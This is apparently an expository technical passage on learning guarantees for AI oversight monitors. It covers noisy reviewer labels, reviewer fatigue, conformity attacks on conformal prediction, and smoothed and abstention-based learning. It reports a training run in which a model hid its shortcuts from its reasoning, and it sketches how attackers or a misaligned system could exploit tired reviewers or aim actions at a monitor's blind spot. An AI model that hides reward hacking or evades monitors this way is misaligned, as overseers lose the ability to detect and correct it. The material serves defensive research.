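Reaction can make even ordinary regret grow in proportion to T when a person and an assistant must learn to understand each other. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a repeated game in which only the human knows what they want in each round. The assistant sees what the human does, then acts, and both receive the same reward.

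Suppose that in each round the human has one of three possible wishes but only two signals, and the pair earns 1 whenever the assistant guesses the wish correctly. In hindsight, the pair could have ignored the rarest wish and used one signal for each of the others, which would have earned the reward in at least two thirds of the rounds.

If whatever determines the wishes (theorists call it nature) can react to earlier rounds, it can keep the pair's success rate at or below one half. The assistant can guess a wish correctly more than half the time only if some signal usually leads it to guess that wish. Each signal can do this for only one wish, so with three wishes and two signals, there is always a wish that the assistant guesses correctly at most half the time, and nature chooses that one. Over T rounds, regret is at least T/6, or about 167,000 in a million rounds. With N wishes and N −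 1 signals, it is at least (N − 2)/(2N) × T, which approaches half of all rounds as N grows. Randomising does not help, because the human and the assistant draw their choices independently and nature needs only their probabilities.

The positive results of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues apply only when nature fixes all the wishes before the game begins. In that case, the pair can efficiently earn about 63 percent of what the best fixed pair of policies would earn, minus a term that grows with T^(3/4), or with √T if the two share a code beforehand. Wishes may change over time, but not in response to the assistant, so a user who asks for harder tasks once the assistant has mastered the easy ones violates this condition.

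Guarantees that limit the total number of errors still hold when the overseen system reacts. If one of 1,024 tests is always right, the halving algorithm makes at most ten mistakes on whatever actions arrive, including any that its own behaviour provoked. The bounds for Hedge and for the rising bar on reviews also hold, but they compare the company only with what it could have done on the actions that arrived. The conformal monitor's coverage bound no longer applies, because it requires an oblivious adversary. Plaut and colleagues compare the agent's whole run with the mentor's in their model of irreversible actions, so their guarantee covers the effects of actions on later situations.

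### Labels that measure approval

In oversight, the labels are a reviewer's verdicts, so a monitor with low regret comes close to what the reviewer approves. The effect of any mistakes the reviewer makes depends on whether they are random.

Suppose reviewers give the wrong verdict on 10 percent of actions, independently of what the action is. A rule that is wrong on a share x of actions then appears wrong on 0.1 + 0.8x of them. Differences between the rules' error rates shrink by a fifth, so the true regret is the apparent regret divided by 0.8. For 1,024 rules and a million actions, Hedge's bound rises from about 1,860 errors to about 2,330. Random errors therefore do little damage to regret bounds if the error rate is well below one half, but they destroy the halving algorithm's guarantee.

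Systematic errors are much worse. Suppose 1 percent of a million actions are of some harmful type, and reviewers approve every action of that type. A rule that correctly blocks these actions appears to make 10,000 more errors than one that lets them pass. With the learning rate that gives the bound above, Hedge reduces the first rule's weight relative to the second by a factor of more than 10^32. More labels with the same error would reduce that relative weight further.

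No algorithm can correct this using the same labels. If reviewers would approve all 10,000 of these actions whether all were harmless or all were harmful, the learner receives the same labels in both cases and behaves the same way. Each decision is wrong in exactly one of the two cases, so the learner makes at least 5,000 errors in one of them.

A company can get better labels by having an expert recheck some verdicts, but these labels are even scarcer. If reviewers check 0.3 percent of actions at random and an expert rechecks 1 percent of those, the expert sees 0.003 percent of all actions. By the M/p formula, a bound of ten mistakes then allows more than 300,000 bad decisions. Human error also limits the guarantees for agents with a mentor, since they ensure only that the agent matches the mentor.

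Training on a faulty label can also change what reviewers see. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means earning the reward without doing the task as intended. Terms related to shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

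A monitor that flagged every shortcut mentioned in the reasoning would have caught about 89 percent of them at the start and 64 percent at the end. According to the model's safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26 percent more common during the run. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same proportion, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silent, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. Anyone who judged the run by how often the reasoning used such terms would have seen a large improvement.

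The passage Cheng quotes also describes a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, in which mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This supports the view that the penalty made the model stop mentioning them. The affected run was small and not part of any production model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. Google cites the episode to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. That policy preserves a source of evidence for overseers, but no theorem guarantees that the reasoning will mention every shortcut.

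### A reviewer worn down by the queries

Query budgets are usually set as if the last review were as good as the first. Turan, whose guard for coding agents scored 125 difficult actions, also modelled a reviewer who tires. In this model, the reviewer catches every dangerous action during the first C reviews. After that, the chance of catching one falls by 2 percentage points with each review until it reaches 20 percent, which happens at the 65th review if C = 25.

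Of the 125 actions, 83 were dangerous, meaning they needed a person's approval or should never have run. Turan varied the risk score at which the guard sends an action to the reviewer, then counted the dangerous actions that got through because the guard released them or the tired reviewer approved them.

| Reviews before the reviewer tires | Safest share to review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
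|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, safety is highest when the guard sends the reviewer only some of the actions. When the guard sends everything, safe actions use up attention that the reviewer needs for dangerous ones later in the queue.

This result comes from a model, and no human reviewers took part. The decline beyond some point follows from the assumed fatigue curve, which Turan did not fit to data. The curve understates errors at the start, since real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh, and overstates them later, since the modeled reviewer never recovers. Turan claims only the general shape of the result and proposes a study with people to measure the real curve.

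An attacker could exploit such fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation with C = 25, a cautious guard sends 88 percent of routine actions to the reviewer. Fifty harmless actions therefore produce 44 reviews, after which the malicious action has about a 40 percent chance of approval. If the guard sends only 26 percent of routine actions, the attacker needs about 100 harmless actions before the reviewer starts to tire, and about 250 to raise the chance of approval to its maximum of 80 percent. The less cautious guard helps only if the malicious action still scores high enough to reach the reviewer.

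Fatigue weakens the guarantee of random review. Suppose one reviewer with C = 25 checks a random 1 percent of 12,500 actions. On average, these 125 reviews catch as much as 61 fully reliable ones. A learner that changes only when a reviewer corrects it may make about 206 bad decisions for each mistake in its bound, instead of 100. If the system errs only when the reviewer is most tired, the figure rises to 500.

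A learner that also treats approvals as labels can do worse. After 50 reviews, the reviewer in this example approves more than half of the dangerous actions. Rules that let such actions pass then appear better than rules that flag them, so learning makes the monitor worse. Learners that may ask a very large number of questions, such as KWIK learners and the cautious imitation learner, depend heavily on a mentor who does not tire. So do Plaut and colleagues' agents, which may ask for help in tens of thousands of rounds out of a million.

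Guarantees with a fixed review budget still hold if the company sets the budget at the number of reviews its reviewers can do reliably. The rising bar, for example, never uses more than k reviews, so its competitive ratio holds if all k are reliable. With a smaller budget, though, the reviewers catch less in total. Turan's guard, which takes the reviewer's load into account, has no comparable theorem and has worked only in simulation.

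### AI systems that influence one another

An agent's inputs increasingly include messages from other agents. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) tested how these messages affect a guarantee established for a model working alone. They gave multiple-choice questions to four open-weight language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each question, conformal prediction produced a set of answers with a probability threshold that made the sets contain the correct answer 90 percent of the time.

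The models then received the same questions with an invented conversation in which six messages from other AI agents all gave the same wrong answer. Coverage fell to 74 percent. Conversations in which the agents disagreed, or all gave the correct answer, did not reduce coverage.

A company that monitors only average coverage might miss a much larger drop on some questions. Hu and Su also combined the four models into one system by averaging their probabilities. Coverage fell from 87 to 47 percent on questions where the system's confidence in the correct answer was only just high enough for the set to include it, although average coverage was still 76 percent. An attacker doesn't need to know the correct answers to find vulnerable questions. One simulated attacker targeted the tenth of the questions on which the system reported the least confidence, and coverage on those fell from 92 to 52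 percent, while overall coverage fell only from 90 to 86 percent.

Such sets often determine when a system asks for help. Under one published rule, the system acts alone if the set contains a single answer and otherwise refers the question to a person. When the messages changed the combined system's top answer from right to wrong, it acted on the attacker's answer 12 percent of the time. With the largest model tested, which has 32 billion parameters, this happened 71 percent of the time. That model was also the most confident before it saw any messages.

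The usual corrections for distribution shift do not solve the problem. One gives more weight to calibration questions that resemble the new ones, but here the questions are identical and only the model's answers have changed. Setting a separate threshold for each model still left coverage well below 90 percent for three of the four models. Calibrating on answers that the models gave under pressure restored average coverage to 90 percent and raised coverage on the most vulnerable questions to 84 percent. But the company has to know what kind of pressure to expect, and the sets become so large that the system acts alone on only 3.6 percent of questions, compared with 44.6 percent without pressure under the original threshold.

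These messages break any guarantee that requires deployment data to resemble calibration data, including the guarantee for Schirmer and colleagues' safety monitor. The query-based monitor of Skalse and colleagues does not need this assumption, and its coverage bound holds for any classifier. The bound therefore still holds if the attacker writes all the messages in advance, but not if the attacker adapts them to the monitor's outputs. Even when it holds, it limits only the average failure rate. With 70 percent coverage guaranteed over a million prompts, the monitor could still fail on every prompt in a tenth that the attacker targets.

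Asking a person when several models disagree is also less safe if all the models read the same messages. In the experiment, averaging the models did not cancel the effect of the false conversation, because it pushed them in the same direction. On the most vulnerable questions, the combined system lost more coverage than three of its four members did. The theorems about disagreement require a correct model on the list, but the messages can corrupt every model at once.

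A company could keep one copy of the model that never sees the other agents' messages, and ask a person whenever its answer differs from the exposed copy's. As in KWIK learning, this prevents an error whenever the isolated copy is right. But for one of the four models, the invented conversation changed the answer on about 75 percent of questions. An attacker could therefore trigger a review on most of the questions it targets and tire the reviewer.

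## When the worst case is too pessimistic

Real oversight is often easier than the theorems assume. The query-based monitor of Skalse and colleagues covered far more prompts than its bound guaranteed. Ordinary users also don't send sequences of actions in which each risk score falls in the middle of the range where an unknown cutoff could still lie. A company that plans for such sequences may pay for reviews it doesn't need or reject a monitor that would have worked.

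Computer scientists had the same problem with the simplex method, a standard way of solving optimisation problems. It can take exponential time in the worst case but is fast in practice. To explain the difference, Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced smoothed analysis, in which an adversary picks the input and random noise then changes it slightly.

### Adversaries who cannot aim exactly

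Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2021), in *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries*, apply this idea to online learning. In each round the adversary picks a probability distribution, and chance draws the input from it. The distribution is σ-smooth, for some σ between 0 and 1, if every set A of inputs satisfies

D(A) ≤ U(A)/σ,

where D(A) is the probability that the adversary's distribution gives to A, and U(A) is the share of all possible inputs that lie in A. If σ is 1, every input is equally likely and the adversary has no choice. If σ is 0.01, the adversary can make any type of input up to 100 times as common as it would be at random. The adversary knows the algorithm and may react to everything that has happened so far.

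With this restriction, bisection no longer works. Suppose a learner knows the cutoff lies in some interval. A new score inside the interval splits it in two, and the learner gives the answer that is right if the cutoff lies in the larger part. Every mistake then at least halves the interval. After 27 mistakes, the interval is less than a hundred-millionth wide, and with σ = 0.01 the next score has less than a one-in-a-million chance of falling inside it. The learner therefore makes fewer than 28 mistakes in expectation over a million actions, whereas an unrestricted adversary could force a mistake on every action. Even if σ is one in a million, the limit rises only to 41.

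More generally, learnability now depends on the VC dimension d, as it does for independent draws. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the rules in a class can label in every possible way. Cutoffs on one score have d = 1. Rules that flag everything on one side of a straight line through a chart of two scores have d = 3, because they can label the corners of a triangle in all eight ways but can't label any four points in all sixteen. Linear rules that weigh 100 scores have d = 101. All these classes have infinite Littlestone dimension.

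If no rule is always right, the lowest achievable regret against a σ-smooth adversary is about √(Td ln(T/(dσ))), ignoring constants and smaller terms. For cutoffs (d = 1), with a million actions and σ = 0.01, that is about 4,300 more errors than the best rule makes.

The algorithm is Hedge on a finite list of rules, such as 100,000 evenly spaced cutoffs. Any other cutoff lies within 0.00001 of a listed one, and the two disagree only about scores between them. Each action has at most a 0.001 probability of such a score, which comes to at most about 1,000 in a million actions. Hedge's regret over the 100,000 rules is at most about 2,400, so its regret against any cutoff chosen in advance is at most about 3,400.

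To cover the best cutoff in hindsight, Haghtalab and colleagues have to show that an adaptive adversary cannot concentrate scores between any two neighbouring cutoffs. They imagine many uniformly random draws in each round, 1,850 in this example, and match them to the adversary's choices so that, with 99 percent probability, all million scores are among the 1.85 billion draws. Uniformly random draws rarely cluster in a small region, so the scores rarely do either.

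This algorithm needs the base distribution as an input, which is uniform here but could be another. Blanchard (2024), in *Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning without Knowledge of the Base Measure*, considers that a strong assumption and gives the first algorithm that doesn't need it when no rule is always right. Voitovych, Block and colleagues (2026) give a faster one in *Oracle-Efficient and Parameter-Free Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning*. In each round, it adds random noise to the record of past losses and follows the rule that then fits best. It also doesn't need σ or the number of rounds as inputs.

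But its regret grows with d√(T/σ), and no algorithm can improve the dependence on σ without knowing the base distribution. For cutoffs and a million actions, ignoring constants and logarithms, this gives a bound of 10,000 errors at σ = 0.01 and 100,000 at σ = 0.0001. If the learner knows the base distribution, the same decrease in σ raises the bound only from 4,300 to 4,800.

Drifting user traffic can be smooth in this sense. Suppose the mix of requests changes every month for a year, and requests within a month are independent. No type of request is more than twelve times as common in any month as it is in the average of the twelve mixes, so σ is at least 1/12, even if December's requests have nothing in common with January's.

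Prompts crafted by an attacker are not smooth. An attacker who sees which requests get through can word each new one to land exactly where the monitor is unsure. σ is then practically zero, and the bound guarantees nothing. Plaut and colleagues assume smooth inputs when they require only a finite VC dimension, so that version of their guarantee does not cover such an attacker either.

### Ordinary traffic with injected attacks

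In *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) let the adversary choose exact inputs but also let the learner abstain instead of predicting a label. Clean inputs are independent draws from one distribution. The adversary may inject any input it chooses instead, in any number of rounds, and the learner does not know which inputs are clean. Every wrong prediction counts as an error, but an abstention counts only if the input was clean. The setting assumes that some rule in the class is always right, even on injected inputs.

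In practice, a monitor can abstain by asking for human review or by using a cautious default. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) mentions content moderation as a use for such a default.

For cutoffs, a learner that abstains whenever the remaining cutoffs disagree never makes a mistake, even if the adversary uses all its inputs to bisect the remaining range. Among n clean inputs, only the nearest one on each side of the cutoff would have caused an abstention if it had come last. The nth clean input therefore causes an abstention with probability at most 2/n, so the expected number of abstentions on clean inputs is at most about 28 over a million rounds.

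This strategy is too cautious for richer classes. If a rule may flag any short interval of scores, for instance, the learner can almost never exclude that a new score lies in one. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, solve this for a learner that knows the clean distribution. Let ρ_k be the probability that the remaining rules can label k random clean inputs in every possible way. The learner tracks its uncertainty as

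Θ = ρ₀ + βρ₁ + β²ρ₂ + … + β^d ρ_d,

where β is a parameter. For each input, it calculates what Θ would be after each of the two labels. If both values exceed three quarters of the current one, it abstains. Otherwise it predicts the label with the larger value, so a mistake reduces Θ by at least a quarter. Θ starts at no more than (1 + β)^d and never falls below 1, which limits the mistakes to d ln(1 + β)/ln(4/3). A clean input causes an abstention with a probability of at most 2/β.

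When d = 10 and both β and the number of rounds are one million, the learner makes at most 480 mistakes and abstains on at most two clean inputs in expectation, even against an adaptive adversary. The earlier bounds of Goel and colleagues allow about 1,400 mistakes and 60 abstentions on clean inputs.

The guarantee is much weaker when the learner does not know the clean distribution. Edelman and Goel (2026) prove in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* that total error grows at least as fast as √T for some classes of VC dimension 1. In a run of a million rounds, their adversary uses about 1,000 blocks, each with its own distribution, and only one, chosen at random, is clean. An abstention has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of counting as an error. Predicting is about as risky, because roughly one input in a thousand has the opposite label from the others in its block, and the learner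 cannot recognise that input the first time it appears.

Against an oblivious adversary, Blanchard and colleagues found that the best possible trade-off over T rounds is about T^α mistakes and dT^(1−α) abstentions on clean inputs, for any α from 0 up to 1. With d = 10 and a million rounds, ignoring constants, a learner could make 1,000 mistakes and abstain on 10,000 clean inputs, or make 100 mistakes and abstain on 100,000. Against an adaptive adversary, their bound covers linear rules but has an extra term that exceeds a million even for rules that use two scores.

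The model also fits human review poorly. The theory doesn't penalize abstentions on injected inputs, but if an attacker injects 100,000 strange requests, the monitor may send them all to a reviewer. The method works better when abstaining means blocking the request.

The learner with a known distribution also needs to find out which of its predictions were wrong, though it can do without labels on the cases where it abstains. In oversight, reviewers label the cases the monitor refers to them, but usually nobody checks its predictions. If reviewers check a random 1 percent of the predictions, the limit of 480 mistakes rises to 48,000 under the M/p formula.

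### Asking less on easy streams

A smoothed guarantee no longer holds when its assumption fails, but the query strategy of Castro and colleagues keeps Hedge's regret bound on every sequence. Labels are requested more often when the weighted rules disagree. Even when the rules agree completely, a label is requested with probability η/3, where η is Hedge's learning rate. Labels are rare at this minimum rate, but each has more influence, and a single observed error reduces a rule's weight by a factor of about 20.

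The saving depends on Δ, the smallest gap in any round between the best rule's expected loss and another rule's. If the best rule errs on 2 percent of actions and the next best on 12 percent, Δ is 0.1. Once the best rule has nearly all the weight, the monitor rarely requests a label. Over n rounds, it needs about √n/Δ² labels, ignoring constants and logarithms. For a million actions with Δ = 0.1, that is 100,000 labels.

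Because of its constants, the full bound for 32 rules and a million actions is about 446,000 labels even at Δ = 0.5, and at Δ = 0.1 it guarantees no saving. The method did better in simulations with 50,000 rounds and 225 rules, where its regret was only slightly higher than with every label and it used far fewer labels. But even on the easiest stream it needs at least about 1,800 labels per million actions, which leaves little of a 3,000-label budget for finding the best rule.

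If some rule is always right, a simpler version makes no more mistakes on average than the halving algorithm's limit. It asks a human with probability 1/log₂(1/s), where s is the minority's share of the remaining rules. If a monitor starts with 1,024 rules and one disagrees with the rest, it asks with probability 1/10, and it still makes at most ten mistakes on average.

### Measured shift in safety classifiers

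How much a shift harms real monitors has to be measured. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested two small classifiers based on DeBERTa and two larger ones, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. Each stream contained 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 of a new kind, such as paraphrased harmful requests, public jailbreak prompts, or prompts with a suffix optimised to fool a classifier. A detector compared the classifier's latest 100 or 200 scores with those from the start of the stream, so it needed no labels.

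The detector eventually raised an alarm in all 800 runs. In 86.8 percent of them, it raised the alarm after the change and raised none on a parallel stream without any change. With a window of 100 scores, the average delay was about 40 prompts.

Correcting for the change was harder. Beforehand, the classifiers' prediction sets contained the right label about 90 percent of the time. On paraphrased harmful prompts, this coverage fell to about 18 percent for Llama Guard and 19 percent for ShieldGemma. The usual correction, which gives more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new prompts, barely helped three of the four classifiers. They represent each prompt with hundreds or thousands of numbers, and with that many, the method could not detect any resemblance. After Leong compressed these representations to 32 numbers, coverage on jailbreak prompts rose from 55.5 to 88.5 percent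 for Llama Guard and from 69 to 89.5 percent for ShieldGemma.

These drops probably overstate the effect of ordinary drift, because the calibration examples were all harmless and the new prompts were all harmful. Leong describes the benchmark as testing whether a constructed change can be detected, not how accuracy declines in use.

Realistic traffic also made detection less reliable. When harmless prompts came from five different sources, the false alarm rate rose from 4.3 to 23.4 percent. In a simulation that mixed attacks into ordinary traffic, the detector didn't catch the change at least 80 percent of the time until attacks made up 20 percent of prompts. A method that adds up small deviations reached that detection rate when attacks made up only 4 percent, the lowest share tested, but it took about 930 prompts.

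The detector that used DeBERTa's scores usually failed against deliberate attacks. When Leong streamed 22 prompts with suffixes optimised against DeBERTa, the detector missed the change in 38 of 40 runs, because the suffixes had lowered most of the prompts' scores to the level of harmless ones. A second classifier, Llama Guard, helped by flagging 37 of 49 attacks that DeBERTa scored as safe.

### Planning for a milder adversary

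Most people who use an AI system never study its monitor. A smooth adversary is therefore a reasonable model for a company that uses AI to sort support tickets, and guarding against perfect bisection would waste human reviews.

A capable misaligned system would make that assumption false. The monitor's inputs are the system's own actions, so if the system can work out where the monitor is unsure, it can choose actions that fall exactly there. It can also behave normally for months first, so past traffic cannot show that σ will stay large. The injection model is better suited to such a system. If the clean distribution is known and the monitor receives labels on its wrong predictions, the limit of 480 mistakes holds even when the system chooses every input, but the monitor may then abstain on nearly everything.

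Sometimes a company can make the mild assumption true by adding random noise to every risk score. If the noise is spread evenly over 1 percent of the range, nobody can aim a score more precisely than that. σ is then about 0.01, and the regret bound of roughly 4,300 holds even against a system that knows the algorithm. The noise causes some errors near the cutoff. It also doesn't help if the system can make a harmful action look harmless, because regret compares the monitor only with other cutoffs on the same misleading score.
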